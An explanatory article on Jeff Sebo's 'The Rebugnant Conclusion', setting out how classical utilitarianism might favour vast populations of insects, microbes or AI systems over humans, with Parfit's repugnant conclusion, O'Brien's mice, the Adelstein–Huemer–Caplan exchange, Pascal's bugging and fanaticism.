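# Jeff Sebo's "The Rebugnant Conclusion": utilitarianism, insects, microbes and AI systems

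## The paper, its assumptions and Parfit's repugnant conclusion

Jeff Sebo's *The Rebugnant Conclusion* is about what utilitarianism implies if insects, microbes and AI systems have lives that can go well or badly. Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, argues that if vast populations of such beings have more total welfare than humans do, a utilitarian should put them ahead of humans, all else equal. He recommends that utilitarians accept this in theory, but thinks they may be able to limit or avoid some of it in practice, partly because people know so little about how to help tiny creatures and partly because the long-term future depends on what happens to humanity. The journal *Ethics, Policy & Environment* published the article online in April 2023 (volume 26, issue 2, pages 249 to 264).

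The title is a pun on the "repugnant conclusion", a problem that the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Sebo's *curriculum vitae* (2026) lists Parfit as a member of his dissertation committee. It also lists a talk Sebo gave under the pun title at Oxford in December 2021, more than a year before the article came out.

In this debate, sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Vox's *What's more likely to be sentient* (2026), an interview with Sebo, distinguishes it from consciousness, which is just having a subjective point of view. Sebo equates sentience with the capacity for welfare, which is how well or badly a being's life goes for it. He measures welfare by pleasure and pain, so it is net positive when the pleasure outweighs the pain.

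### Classical utilitarianism

Sebo works with the classical form of utilitarianism, which combines hedonism, totalism and a maximizing rule about right action.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Everything else matters through its effects on pleasure and pain. In Sebo's example, knowledge is good to the degree that it promotes more pleasure than pain, and bad to the degree that it promotes more pain than pleasure.

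Totalism holds that one population is better than another if it contains more total welfare. A totalist therefore prefers a world with more pleasure overall to one with less, even if the worst-off members have more in the second. Totalists still have reason to help the poor, because an extra $1,000 usually does more for someone on a low income than for someone on a high one, but they don't give a benefit extra weight just because it goes to the worst off.

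The maximizing rule applies these rankings to acts. An act is right only if it produces the best total available. A donor who creates 90 units of pleasure by giving to one charity acts wrongly if giving to another would have created 100, even though the donation does a lot of good. Sebo also allows a "scalar" version, on which acts are more or less right depending on how much good they do.

Of the three parts, hedonism provides a common measure, so that a person's pleasure and an ant's can be added together. Totalism allows many small amounts of welfare to add up to more than a few large ones. Maximizing implies that if a population would be better, we ought to bring it about. A critic can try to stop the argument by attacking any of the three.

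Sebo assumes utilitarianism for simplicity, because the questions are complicated enough without applying several moral theories at once. He does not defend it against its rivals. For most people in most situations, he favours a pluralist morality, partly about consequences and partly about things like rights. He argues that utilitarians should accept this pluralism because promoting welfare sometimes requires respecting rights, and that rights theorists should accept it because respecting rights sometimes requires promoting welfare. People who disagree about theory can also use it as common ground for policy. In the Vox interview, he gave the utilitarian reason for it, which is that thinking this way tends to do more good than pursuing welfare alone.

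Sebo also thinks that the problem reaches well beyond utilitarianism. Any theory that includes a duty to help others, or a duty not to harm them, needs an answer for cases where someone can help either a few large animals or a great many small ones, but not both. That seems right, but such a theory need not lead to the utilitarian's answer. Someone can accept a duty to help but deny that tiny benefits to enormous numbers ever add up to more than a large benefit to one, and so may still side with the large animals.

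### What Sebo assumes about minds and about helping

The article also rests on three empirical assumptions.

Sebo assumes that a very wide range of beings might be sentient. He thinks mammals are more likely to be sentient than insects, and insects more likely than microbes or the AI systems of 2023, but he doesn't put the probability at zero for any of them because of the problem of other minds. Each of us has direct access only to our own mind, and theories of consciousness disagree widely about which other beings are conscious. Higher-order thought theories, on which a mental state is conscious only if its owner has some awareness of being in it, imply that only some of these beings are conscious. All of them are conscious if panpsychism is right that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world. Sebo thinks nobody can justifiably be certain either way until this dispute is much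 closer to being resolved.

Sebo also assumes that beings with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare. More complex neural systems for pleasure and pain plausibly allow more of both at a given moment, and a longer life allows more over time. He needs only this general tendency, and does not claim that welfare rises in proportion to neuron counts or years lived. He thereby concedes to ordinary opinion that one human matters more than one insect in almost any straightforward comparison, so any priority insects gain has to come from their numbers.

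The remaining assumption is that a utilitarian must consider tractability and indirect effects as well as population size. Tractability is the extent to which we know how to help a group and are able to do so. If people affect huge numbers of insects but have no idea what would improve an insect's life, they may have no duty to try. Indirect effects are the later consequences of helping, above all for the number and welfare of sentient beings in the far future. Sebo expects both considerations to favour humans for now, but still to leave small animals with a much larger claim than anyone currently honours.

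### Parfit's repugnant conclusion

Parfit's repugnant conclusion concerned only people. As he stated it in 1984, for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger imaginable population whose existence would be better, other things equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit described those lives as painless and drab, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes". He compared the world that the total view ranks best to a vast heap of milk bottles, each containing a single drop, which might hold more milk than any smaller number of full bottles.

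Sebo illustrates the problem with two populations. Population A has one million people with one million units of pleasure each, and Population B has two million people with 999,999 units each. Many people would choose B because it has twice as many people, each almost exactly as happy, and so nearly twice the total pleasure. Sebo then repeats the step, each time doubling the population and taking one unit from everyone.

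| Doublings | People | Units each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion |
| 1 | 2 million | 999,999 | 1.999998 trillion |
| 2 | 4 million | 999,998 | 3.999992 trillion |
| 3 | 8 million | 999,997 | 7.999976 trillion |
| 999,998 | about 2.5 × 10^301,035 | 2 | about 5 × 10^301,035 |
| 999,999 | about 5 × 10^301,035 | 1 | about 5 × 10^301,035 |

If everyone has *u* units of pleasure before a step, the step multiplies the total by 2 × (1 − 1/*u*). This factor is 1.999998 at a million units, 1.98 at a hundred and 1.8 at ten. The gain shrinks much only in the last few steps, and the final step, from two units to one, adds nothing because halving everyone's pleasure cancels doubling the population. Sebo makes a small slip in describing the last population as having nearly twice the pleasure of the one before. Tripling the population at that step would repair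 the sequence. Even without that change, the last population, roughly 10^301,036 people, has vastly more pleasure than the first, so a totalist must rank it higher.

Anyone who thinks each population is better than the one before, and who accepts that "better than" is transitive, has to accept that the last population is better than the first. Parfit spent decades looking for a step to reject. In 1986 he tried perfectionism, the view that a change might be for the worse if it destroyed one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, even if it greatly benefited the people affected. He admitted that this view seemed to him "at times, crazy".

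Thirty years later, Parfit (2016) gave a more developed reply in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* He argued that when two outcomes differ in quality as well as quantity, there may be no precise fact about how they compare. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, even though the first life is plainly worse than the last. "Not worse than" is therefore not transitive, unlike "better than". So Parfit could say that each larger, slightly less happy population is at most *imprecisely* equal to the one before, and that the drab world at the end of the sequence is still worse than the splendid one at the start. He conceded that, in the hardest version of the argument, denying that the larger populations are better is not plausible on its own, but he accepted this because he found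 the repugnant conclusion harder to believe.

Parfit's reply is hard to reconcile with Sebo's numbers, which put all pleasure on one scale. Parfit himself said that his view makes no sense for values that correspond to positions on a scale. To use his reply, a utilitarian would have to give up the simple hedonism Sebo starts from.

A different response is that nobody will ever face the choice. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms, so 10^301,036 people could not exist. The number is that large mostly because the population doubles at every one-unit step. Slightly more than a trillion people at one unit each would already have more total well-being than population A. But a trillion is also too many. O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, reaches a similar figure by starting with Parfit's ten billion people and supposing that lives in the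 larger population contain a hundredth of the well-being. He cites a United Nations survey of 65 estimates of how many people the planet can support. Most fall between 8 and 16 billion, and only one is as high as a trillion.

Parfit did not think this rescued the total view. He granted that no one could face the choice in practice, but called the obstacle merely technical. He imagined someone who believes that only the prevention of suffering matters, so that painlessly destroying all life on Earth would be the best outcome. If that person also thinks this outcome would be very bad, they cannot defend their belief by adding that nobody can bring it about. This seems correct as a test of how a theory ranks outcomes. What to do is a separate question, and O'Brien treats it as one. He reports the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument that totalism, applied to real human populations, would favour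 a large population with a fairly high level of well-being, because crowding people until they lived at bare subsistence would reduce the total.

### The 2021 statement in *Utilitas*

By the time Sebo wrote, much of the field had grown impatient with rejecting theories because they entail the repugnant conclusion. In 2021 the journal *Utilitas* published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement by 29 researchers, including Zuber, Venkatesh and Sebo. Their main claim is that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it entails the conclusion. They add that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles, but that this is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive.

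The signatories did not endorse the repugnant conclusion, and they did not agree on why implying it should not rule out a theory. Some distrust the intuition against it because people grasp very large numbers poorly, may picture themselves among the happy few, and may mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one. Others point out that the enormous population may never be a real option, or doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the comparison. Zuber and colleagues also quote a late remark in which Parfit called part of his earlier reasoning a "mistake" because strong arguments do not fail merely by having implausible conclusions. They acknowledge that he might never have accepted their claims.

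When Spears (2021), one of the signatories, announced the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, some readers objected to its format. One commenter likened it to a petition, and another saw it as an appeal to authority. Spears answered that it takes a substantive position and that joint statements on method are common in other fields. The critics have a point about the signatures, which are weak evidence compared with the arguments the statement summarizes. For Sebo's purposes, the statement implies that utilitarians need not abandon their theory because it leads to a repugnant conclusion, but it gives no positive reason to accept the theory.

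### Animals in population ethics before Sebo

The arithmetic works even if the beings aren't human, and several people had noticed this before 2023. Sebo says he builds on the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who proposed a "welfare biology" of animal consciousness and suffering in 1995, and on Oscar Horta and Brian Tomasik, who wrote about the suffering of wild animals in 2010 and 2015.

Others had applied the repugnant conclusion to other species. O'Brien credits Torbjörn Tännsjö with observing in 2002 that it ought to be about sentient beings, and that rejecting a world with more welfare because its inhabitants are not human might be speciesist. In 2021 Williamson argued that "critical-level" theories, on which an extra life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, fail for animals whether the threshold is the same for every species or varies between them. Parfit had traced human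 evolution back to some of the earliest sentient animals, whose slight pleasures he compared to those of lizards basking in the sun. He thought it repugnant to prefer any number of these animals to many people living the best human lives.

O'Brien points out that small animals need far fewer resources than people do. The resource limits that rule out a world of a trillion people in practice are therefore much less of a barrier to a world with trillions of small animals.

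## From few humans to many insects

Sebo replaces Parfit's vast, drab population of people with ants. If we have to choose between creating humans and creating ants, and the ants would experience more pleasure in total, then classical utilitarianism implies that we should create the ants, all else equal. Sebo calls this implication the rebugnant conclusion. According to *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, anyone who faces it in the real world must meet these conditions:

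- They have a real choice between bringing about a small population of large animals and a large population of small ones.
- The small animals would have less welfare on average than the large ones, but more in total.
- The small animals would have net positive welfare.

O'Brien reaches a similar result gradually. He replaces a million happy humans with two million chimpanzees, each more than half as happy as a human, and then replaces the chimpanzees with four million dogs, each more than half as happy as a chimpanzee. Every step raises total happiness. The sequence might end with oysters whose lives are barely worth living. If each oyster is a millionth as happy as one of the original humans, a trillion oysters match the total happiness of the original million, and any larger number exceeds it.

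### The arithmetic

To compare the two populations, multiply the number of individuals in each by their average welfare. Insects have more in total if

number of insects × welfare per insect > number of humans × welfare per human.

In a 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Should we widen our moral circles to include animals, insects, and AIs?*, Sebo said that about 8 billion humans and between one and ten quintillion insects (10^18 to 10^19) are alive. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) use the higher insect figure in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. At that figure, there are 1.25 billion insects for every human, so insects have as much total welfare as humanity if each has one 1.25-billionth of a human's welfare. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think it is reasonable to suppose that many insects can feel at least a millionth as much pleasure and pain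 as an average human. If every insect had exactly a millionth of a human's welfare, insects would have 1,250 times as much total welfare as humanity.

| Welfare of one insect, as a share of one human's | Insects' total with 10^18 insects (humanity = 1) | Insects' total with 10^19 insects (humanity = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | 12,500 | 125,000 |
| One millionth | 125 | 1,250 |
| One billionth | 0.125 | 1.25 |
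| One 1.25-billionth | 0.1 | 1 |

These figures count the insects alive at one time, so an insect's welfare has to be compared with a human's over the same period, such as a day. An insect that lives for three weeks has far less welfare over its life than a human does, but another replaces it when it dies. The multiplication gives only the size of the total, which would be an enormous amount of suffering if insects' lives are mostly painful.

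Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, takes a case from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker* that meets all of Sebo's conditions by stipulation. The yayfly is an engineered gnat whose larvae feed on kelp. The adults have no mouths and spend their few hours of life in bliss, dying before the pleasure wears off. Schwitzgebel supposes that producing a hundred million yayflies a day takes the same resources as keeping one human alive for a day, that each yayfly gets a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime, and that a human lives for 100,000 days. The resources for one human life would then produce ten trillion yayflies, with as much pleasure as ten million human lives. Even if there is only a one in a thousand chance that yayflies feel anything, the expected pleasure equals that of ten thousand human lifetimes. (Schwitzgebel gives a thousand, but his figures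 multiply to ten thousand.) He suggests that anyone who thinks it wrong to put the yayflies first should consider whether classical utilitarianism is mistaken.

### Why Sebo accepts the conclusion

Sebo thinks it is better to accept the conclusion than to give up the parts of utilitarianism that lead to it. He points out that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, so one such implication isn't enough to refute a theory. He also thinks people would find this implication implausible even if it were correct, because they favour themselves and their own species, prefer things as they are, and are insensitive to differences in scale.

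This gives us a reason to trust the intuition less, but no reason to think the conclusion is true. Bias in favour of our own species can't be the whole explanation, because many people also find Parfit's original conclusion repugnant, and it concerns only humans. Insensitivity to scale is a better candidate, since it could distort judgments about both cases.

### Rejecting part of the theory

Someone who gives up hedonism might deny that human and ant well-being are comparable at all. Sebo cites the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's work on animals for this option. But a theory without any such comparisons gives no guidance when human interests conflict with those of ants, or of dogs. Another option is to follow John Stuart Mill in ranking "higher" pleasures, such as those of art and thought, above any amount of simple pleasure. On the strong version of this view, one human life with higher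 pleasures is better than any number of lives without them, which O'Brien finds as implausible as the repugnant conclusion itself. Merely adding other goods to the list beside pleasure isn't enough, because as long as pleasure still counts and still adds up, a large enough number of ants will outweigh the humans.

Someone who gives up totalism might rank worlds by average welfare instead, which favours humans over ants. But this view also favours a world with one ecstatic person over one with eight billion people who are very slightly less happy. And it implies that adding happy ants to a world of humans makes that world worse, even if the ants affect nobody. Critical-level theories face the problem Williamson identified of finding a threshold that works for different species.

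Giving up the maximizing rule is a smaller concession, but it solves less of the problem. A utilitarian who requires only a good enough outcome can say that nobody has to create the ants, and so can one who ranks acts as better or worse without requiring any of them. But both still have to say that the world with the ants is better, and that there is therefore some reason to bring it about.

Another option is to limit how small benefits add up across individuals. Limited aggregationists hold that many weaker claims to help can sometimes, but not always, outweigh a competing stronger one. On this view, saving many people's legs might outweigh saving one person's life, but curing headaches never could, however many people had them. If an ant's pleasure is as trivial next to a human life as a headache is next to death, no number of ants can take priority over the human.

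Joe Horton argues that these views face a "fatal dilemma". Some versions imply that when claims are added to both sides, a losing group can overtake a winning group even if the winning group gains more and stronger claims. Other versions imply that two groups can each beat a rival group, yet lose when they combine against their combined rivals. Hart (2025), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, replies that the first implication would be devastating, but that limited aggregationists can avoid it. He accepts that they can't avoid the second, but doesn't think it is devastating.

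If Hart is right, limited aggregation is a serious alternative. But it is a view about competing claims to aid, and a human or an ant that doesn't exist yet may have no claim to be created. The view therefore applies more naturally to choosing between helping existing humans and helping existing insects than to Sebo's choice about whom to create.

### Whether people could give insects good lives

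Sebo's worry about tractability mainly concerns the quality of the animals' lives. People can create more humans and other large animals and make it likely that they will have good lives. Creating more insects is about as easy, but making their lives good is harder, especially if they keep reproducing by r-selection, the evolutionary strategy of having a great many young, most of which die early.

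Suppose a female insect has 500 young and the population stays the same size. On average, two of them survive to replace their parents, and the other 498 die before breeding. Many starve or are eaten. A life that lasts a few days and ends this way may well contain more pain than pleasure, and nearly all insects ever born would have such lives. A larger population would then have a more negative total welfare, however happy the few survivors were.

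High infant mortality does not prove that total welfare is negative, because the deaths add little pain if the young die almost instantly or before they can feel anything. O'Brien cites philosophers on both sides of the question.

Sebo guesses that utilitarianism won't require people to prioritize creating small animals in the near future, though that could change as people learn how to help them. But farming, deforestation and development already affect how many small animals exist, and he thinks utilitarians should count these effects now. Creating more of these animals counts in favor of a policy if their lives are good and against it if their lives are bad.

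### O'Brien's mice

O'Brien thinks tractability is less of an obstacle than Sebo suggests. R-selection causes mass early death in the wild, but people can control the breeding of captive animals and give them enough food. It is also hard to tell what makes an insect's life go well. O'Brien avoids this difficulty by choosing small mammals, whose pleasures are easier to recognize.

O'Brien's main argument is that totalists can treat the human repugnant conclusion as purely hypothetical, but not the animal version. To bring about the human version, governments would have to find resources for so many people and control human reproduction indefinitely, which would be almost impossible, make people miserable and violate their autonomy. Controlling how mice breed is easy by comparison and probably wrongs them only slightly, if at all. People were already farming between 250 and 600 billion crustaceans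 and between 51 and 167 billion fish in 2017. O'Brien grants that farmed animals' lives may not be worth living, but farmers aim to produce cheap food. He thinks people who aimed at welfare instead could probably keep huge numbers of small animals in good conditions.

To compare species, O'Brien introduces "efficiency of welfare production", the amount of welfare an animal gets from a given amount of resources. On his figures, a human eats 1.8 kg of food a day and a mouse eats 3 g, so the food for one human can feed 600 mice. If a mouse gets a hundredth as much pleasure from its food as a human does, the 600 mice together get six times as much as the human. The human gets at least as much pleasure as all the mice together only if a human's pleasure is at least 600 times as great as a mouse's.

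O'Brien thinks the real difference is much smaller. The research organization Rethink Priorities has estimated how intense different animals' good and bad feelings can be, putting pigs at slightly over half the human range and chickens at a third. From these figures, O'Brien guesses a quarter for mice. The 600 mice could then have 150 times as much pleasure at any moment as the human they replace. A mouse lives for about two years and a human for about eighty, so each mouse has about 1/160 of a human's lifetime welfare. Mice's shorter lives make average lifetime welfare much lower but don't reduce the total welfare per unit of food, because when one mouse dies its keeper can feed another.

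Comparing food by weight exaggerates the advantage, because human food contains much more water than dry mouse feed. In calories, one human's food would feed roughly 200 mice, which reduces the gain from sixfold to about twofold. Mice also need housing and human care. But if O'Brien's guess of a quarter is anywhere near right, the advantage is large enough to remain after such corrections.

O'Brien uses mice as an illustration and expects that some other species would be more efficient. He also accepts that a world full of happy mice may be socially impossible, since most people aren't totalists and wouldn't cooperate. That still leaves part of the problem, because a committed totalist could keep a colony. About £7 buys enough food to feed one mouse for more than a year. O'Brien thinks it is implausible that utilitarians have most reason to spend their money this way, and he counts this against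 totalism.

A richer theory of welfare might put humans back in first place. The higher pleasures would have to be so much better than simple ones that no practicable number of mice could make up the difference, but they wouldn't have to be infinitely better. A totalist would then have reason to fill the world with people enjoying music and philosophy, and to treat most other animals as a waste of resources. Wilderness would give way to human settlement, and livestock would disappear too, because plant-based food takes fewer resources. O'Brien also dislikes this world, since it has almost as little room for other species as the world of mice. He concludes that people who share his reaction may need a theory on which other things besides welfare make a population valuable.

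### Adelstein's version

In 2025 the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein used Sebo's term "rebugnant conclusion" for a different claim, that how we treat insects is the most important moral issue. He did so in *Ethics and Insecticide*, a transcript of his conversation with Michael Huemer. Sebo's conclusion is about whom to create, and it assumes that the small animals would have good lives. Adelstein is mainly concerned with the suffering of insects that exist now, and he thinks that if they are conscious, most of them have bad lives.

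Adelstein therefore wants there to be fewer insects. He welcomes the spread of civilization because people take over insects' habitats. He suggests charities that save human lives may do more good than charities for farmed animals, because each additional person reduces the number of insects. On this point his view is nearly the opposite of Sebo's conclusion, though both depend on the vast number of insects.

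Huemer accepts the human repugnant conclusion but doubts that it extends to insects. Their brains are about a millionth the size of ours, and he thinks there may be a minimum size or complexity below which nothing is sentient. If sentience comes in degrees, insects might be only a millionth as sentient as people. He also doubts that their lives are good overall.

The suggestion that insects are a millionth as sentient as humans doesn't help Huemer much, since 10^19 insects would still have 1,250 times humanity's total sentience. A threshold that puts insects at exactly zero would help him. Sebo told Vox that he puts the probability of insect sentience at 20 to 40 percent, so he also takes the possibility of zero seriously. Huemer's doubt about whether insects have good lives is a problem for Sebo's version of the argument, but Adelstein shares that doubt and builds his own case on it.

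Adelstein replies that the number of neurons is a poor guide to how intense an experience is, since people in more intense pain generally don't have more active neurons. Huemer isn't convinced, because he is asking whether a creature's total number of neurons affects how strongly it feels everything, and comparing different experiences in the same kind of brain doesn't settle that.

They also disagree about how to interpret insects' behaviour. Huemer mentions reports that badly injured insects keep eating or mating. In a later post, *Michael Huemer is Wrong About Insects* (2026), Adelstein traces this argument to a 1984 paper by Eisemann and gives several reasons why an insect that feels pain might still use an injured leg. Its exoskeleton makes mechanical damage less dangerous, and its body is so light that it gains little by keeping its weight off the leg. It might feel sharp pain at the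 moment of injury but no lasting ache.

He also describes an experiment in which researchers genetically modified insects to detect capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. The insects mostly stopped eating food that contained it, and they writhed more as the dose increased. When the researchers gave them a painkiller, they stopped avoiding the food. This is good evidence that insects have more than a fixed reflex. But Huemer had already pointed out in the conversation that a drug could switch off the mechanism behind pain-like behaviour whether or not the insect felt anything. By the end, he hoped that insects were not sentient but said he couldn't claim to know.

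### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan published the transcript on his blog. He thinks Adelstein answered Huemer's doubts about insect pain, but he draws a very different conclusion. In his prologue to *Ethics and Insecticide*, he argues that if animal suffering matters morally, then insect suffering does too, and ordinary activities such as driving a car or building a house are monstrous. He finds this absurd, so he rejects the premise. In his view, how bad suffering is depends heavily on the sufferer's intelligence.

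Caplan defends this way of arguing in *Reflections on Ethical Vegetarianism, Part 1*. He finds a principle against causing enormous suffering to build a swimming pool plausible, but he finds it much more plausible that causing ants enormous suffering to build one isn't wrong, so he thinks we should give up the principle. He also argues against Adelstein that if bees are better off dead, exterminating them would be good for them. Since bees vastly outnumber people, it might be good overall even if the loss of pollinators caused mass famine. Caplan allows an exception if the loss of bees and people would lead to more insects of other kinds. Adelstein could well use that exception, since he thinks people greatly reduce insect numbers, but he would then be opposing the famine partly because people keep insects from existing.

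In *Bryan Caplan Replied To Me On Bugs*, Adelstein asks readers to imagine learning that every square inch of every wall is a conscious being in agony. Building houses would then be terrible, he argues. People's belief that building houses is fine wouldn't show that the agony doesn't matter, because they formed that belief before they knew about the agony. He thinks the same reasoning applies to insects. The surprising premise in his argument is the factual one, that insects probably account for most of the world's suffering. The moral premise is only that suffering is bad, which he says doesn't require utilitarianism. He has also given up hedonism and thinks that things other than pleasure are good for people.

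This is a good reply to the argument from houses and swimming pools. It doesn't refute Caplan's principle about intelligence, because Caplan could think carefully about insects and still hold it. Adelstein answers that principle separately. He argues that someone on fire isn't reasoning about anything, so it is hard to see why their ability to reason should affect how bad the pain is. The principle also seems to imply that the suffering of severely mentally disabled people matters less. He also distrusts direct intuitions about insects, partly because people are so bad at judging scale that they support paying about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

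Caplan's principle would also have to be extreme to avoid the conclusion. If an insect felt a hundredth as much as a human, and its lower intelligence made that suffering a million times less important, 10^19 insects would still count for 12.5 times as much as all of humanity.

Caplan also questions whether insects have worse lives than people. He says insects are fragile and die quickly, while humans can linger in agony, so the two might be miserable for similar shares of their lives. Adelstein answers that insects probably spend more of their time hungry, thirsty or diseased, and that a week of life that ends in burning to death probably contains more misery than happiness. He suspects most insects starve, but admits the data are poor. If he is wrong and most insects have good lives, his reasoning about their numbers would favour having more of them.

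## Microbes and very small chances of sentience

Sebo gives insects a 20 to 40 percent chance of being sentient, which is too high to ignore. He thinks the real test for utilitarianism is a vast population of beings with a tiny chance of being sentient, such as one in a hundred million. Utilitarians then need a theory of choice under uncertainty as well as a theory of value. Under the standard theory, they should calculate each act's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results, then choose the act with the highest expected value.

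### Pascal's mugging

Sebo starts from "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. In Sebo's version, a mugger asks you for $10 today and promises to invest it and give you $20 tomorrow. If *p* is the probability that the mugger keeps the promise, the expected return is *p* × $20, so paying is worthwhile only if *p* is above one half. It is probably much lower, because the mugger would have to invest the money profitably and come back to pay you.

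The mugger then promises more. Expected value favours paying when the promised sum, multiplied by the probability that you will receive it, is more than $10. Larger promises are harder to believe, so the answer depends on whether the sum grows faster than the probability shrinks. Suppose you give the $20 promise a 1 percent chance, which makes it worth 20 cents. If the mugger promises a thousand times as much and you find this only ten times less likely, you have a 0.1 percent chance of $20,000, which is worth $20, so you should pay.

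You can resist the mugger by assigning the promise a probability that falls at least as fast as the promised sum rises. This is often reasonable, since a stranger is much less likely to hand over a billion dollars than a thousand.

### Pascal's bugging

Sebo applies the same reasoning to minds. The expected welfare of a population is

number of beings × probability that they are sentient × welfare of each one if sentient.

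If the number is large enough, the total can be enormous even when the other two figures are tiny. Sebo calls this implication Pascal's bugging.

Sebo compares the very small chance that microbes are sentient with a tiny chance of bringing about an astronomical number of happy people in the distant future. The arithmetic is the same whether the doubt is about the sentience of microbes that already exist or the existence of people who would certainly be sentient. If someone had a tiny chance of creating a huge number of future microbes, the calculation would include both the chance that the microbes will exist and the chance that they would be sentient.

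Microbes are harder to dismiss than Pascal's mugger, because finding more of them gives us no reason to think they're less likely to be sentient. But microbes of the same kind are probably either all sentient or all not, so a one in a hundred million chance of sentience doesn't mean that one microbe in every hundred million feels something. A utilitarian who prioritizes microbes will therefore almost certainly help nobody.

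In Sebo's example, we choose between creating some number of mammals, a quintillion (10^18) times as many insects, and a septillion (10^24) times as many microbes. There are a million microbes for every insect, so the microbes have more total expected welfare if each has more than a millionth of the expected welfare of an insect. Sebo doesn't give the other numbers, so the values below are only illustrations, except for the 30 percent for insects, which is the middle of his range.

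| Population | Probability of sentience | Welfare of one if sentient (mammal = 1) | Expected total (mammal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mammal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^18 insects | 0.3 | 10^-6 | 3 × 10^11 |
| 10^24 microbes | 10^-3 | 10^-9 | 10^12 |
| 10^24 microbes | 10^-8 | 10^-9 | 10^7 |

If microbes have a one in a thousand chance of being sentient, they outweigh both the insects and the mammal. If the chance is one in a hundred million, they still outweigh the mammal by ten million to one, but the insects outweigh them by 30,000 to one. For microbes to match the insects at that probability, a sentient microbe would need 30 times as much welfare as a sentient insect, which contradicts Sebo's assumption that smaller creatures tend to feel less. The largest population therefore doesn't always carry the most weight, and Sebo says the result depends on the values we choose.

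### Neurons and nematodes

Sebo cites an informal estimate by the blogger Georgia Ray as evidence that real microbes could carry a lot of moral weight. In *How many neurons are there?* (2017), Ray estimated that the Earth contains between 10^23 and 10^24 neurons. Most belong to small land arthropods, fish and nematodes (mostly microscopic worms), and nematodes may have the largest share.

For soil, Ray started from a study of 12 sites around the world that found an average of 9,919 nematodes per kilogram of dry soil. Ray scaled this up to the Earth's land area and doubled it to allow for those living more than 10 cm down. Adding the ocean floor gives about 3.9 × 10^20 nematodes. Ray then multiplied by 302, the number of neurons in the well-studied species *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about average in size, to get about 1.2 × 10^23 neurons.

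The estimate is rough. The abstract gives a total of 10^23 to 10^24 neurons for all animals, but the body of the post gives 10^24 to 3 × 10^24. An older source that Ray cites implies almost twice as many nematodes.

All living humans together have about 7 × 10^20 neurons, so nematodes have roughly 170 times as many. If welfare were proportional to neurons, nematodes would need a chance of sentience above one in 170, or about 0.6 percent, to have more expected welfare than humanity. At one in a hundred million, their expected welfare would be less than two millionths of humanity's. On this assumption, Ray's estimate makes nematodes important only if their chance of being sentient is fairly ordinary, rather than astronomically small as in Pascal's bugging.

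But Sebo warns that the capacity for welfare is unlikely to be a simple function of neuron counts. Different functions give wildly different results, even with the same number of worms:

| One individual's welfare is proportional to | One nematode's welfare if sentient (human = 1) | All nematodes' welfare if sentient (humanity = 1) | Chance of sentience needed to match humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
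| the square root of its neuron count | 6 × 10^-5 | 2.8 million | 1 in 2.8 million |
| its neuron count | 3.5 × 10^-9 | 170 | 1 in 170 |
| the square of its neuron count | 1.2 × 10^-17 | 0.0000006 | impossible |

Nematodes are also a poor guide to other microbes, because they are animals with nervous systems. Bacteria have no neurons, so the neuron estimate is of little use for them, however many there are. To assign bacteria some chance of being sentient, we have to take seriously a theory on which minds don't need neurons, such as panpsychism.

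Ray also traced the sources for the popular claim that there are 10^19 insects, and found that they were mostly counts of springtails and mites, which aren't insects. Ray guessed that only 1 to 5 percent of the animals counted were larger arthropods such as ants and flies. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use the same figure, ten quintillion. If it comes from the same sources, there may be 20 to 100 times fewer true insects than they assume, though springtails and mites might be sentient too.

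### Accepting it, setting the chance at zero, or pleading ignorance

Sebo accepts Pascal's bugging in theory, for much the same reasons he accepts the rebugnant conclusion. As before, a critic could avoid it by rejecting hedonism, totalism or maximizing. Because this problem also involves probabilities, the critic has other options too.

Setting the probability of sentience at exactly zero would avoid the problem, because any number of microbes would then have zero expected welfare. Sebo thinks this is rash, given how little anyone can know about other minds. He finds it more plausible that microbes have so little expected welfare that larger animals still have more in total, though this reply is weaker because it depends on how many microbes there are and how much expected welfare each has.

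Another reply is that we have no idea what is good for a microbe and can therefore leave microbes out of our decisions. Sebo thinks this might work if we know nothing at all, because every act would then be as likely to help them as to harm them, and the two possibilities would cancel out. But if we know even a little, they no longer cancel out completely. Suppose a policy has a 51 percent chance of helping a population and a 49 percent chance of harming it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is 2 percent of what it would be if the policy were certain to help. If the population matters a million times as much as humanity, 2 percent of that is still 20,000 times as much as humanity.

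The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that our evidence supports a figure as exact as 51 percent. If we can say only that the probability is between 40 and 60 percent, the expected effect could be good or bad, and we can't use the calculation to decide what to do. A little knowledge changes the decision only if we can use it to judge whether a good or a bad effect is more likely.

### Fanaticism and its alternatives

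A utilitarian could also change the decision theory by rejecting fanaticism. Fanaticism is the view that a chance of a large enough benefit is better than any given guaranteed benefit, however small the chance. Expected value implies this if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. In Harris's *Summary* of a paper defending fanaticism, a donor can give £1,500 to one of two charities. The first will very probably save a life by distributing mosquito nets. The second hopes to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, which is probably physically impossible. A fanatic would give to the second if success would be valuable enough.

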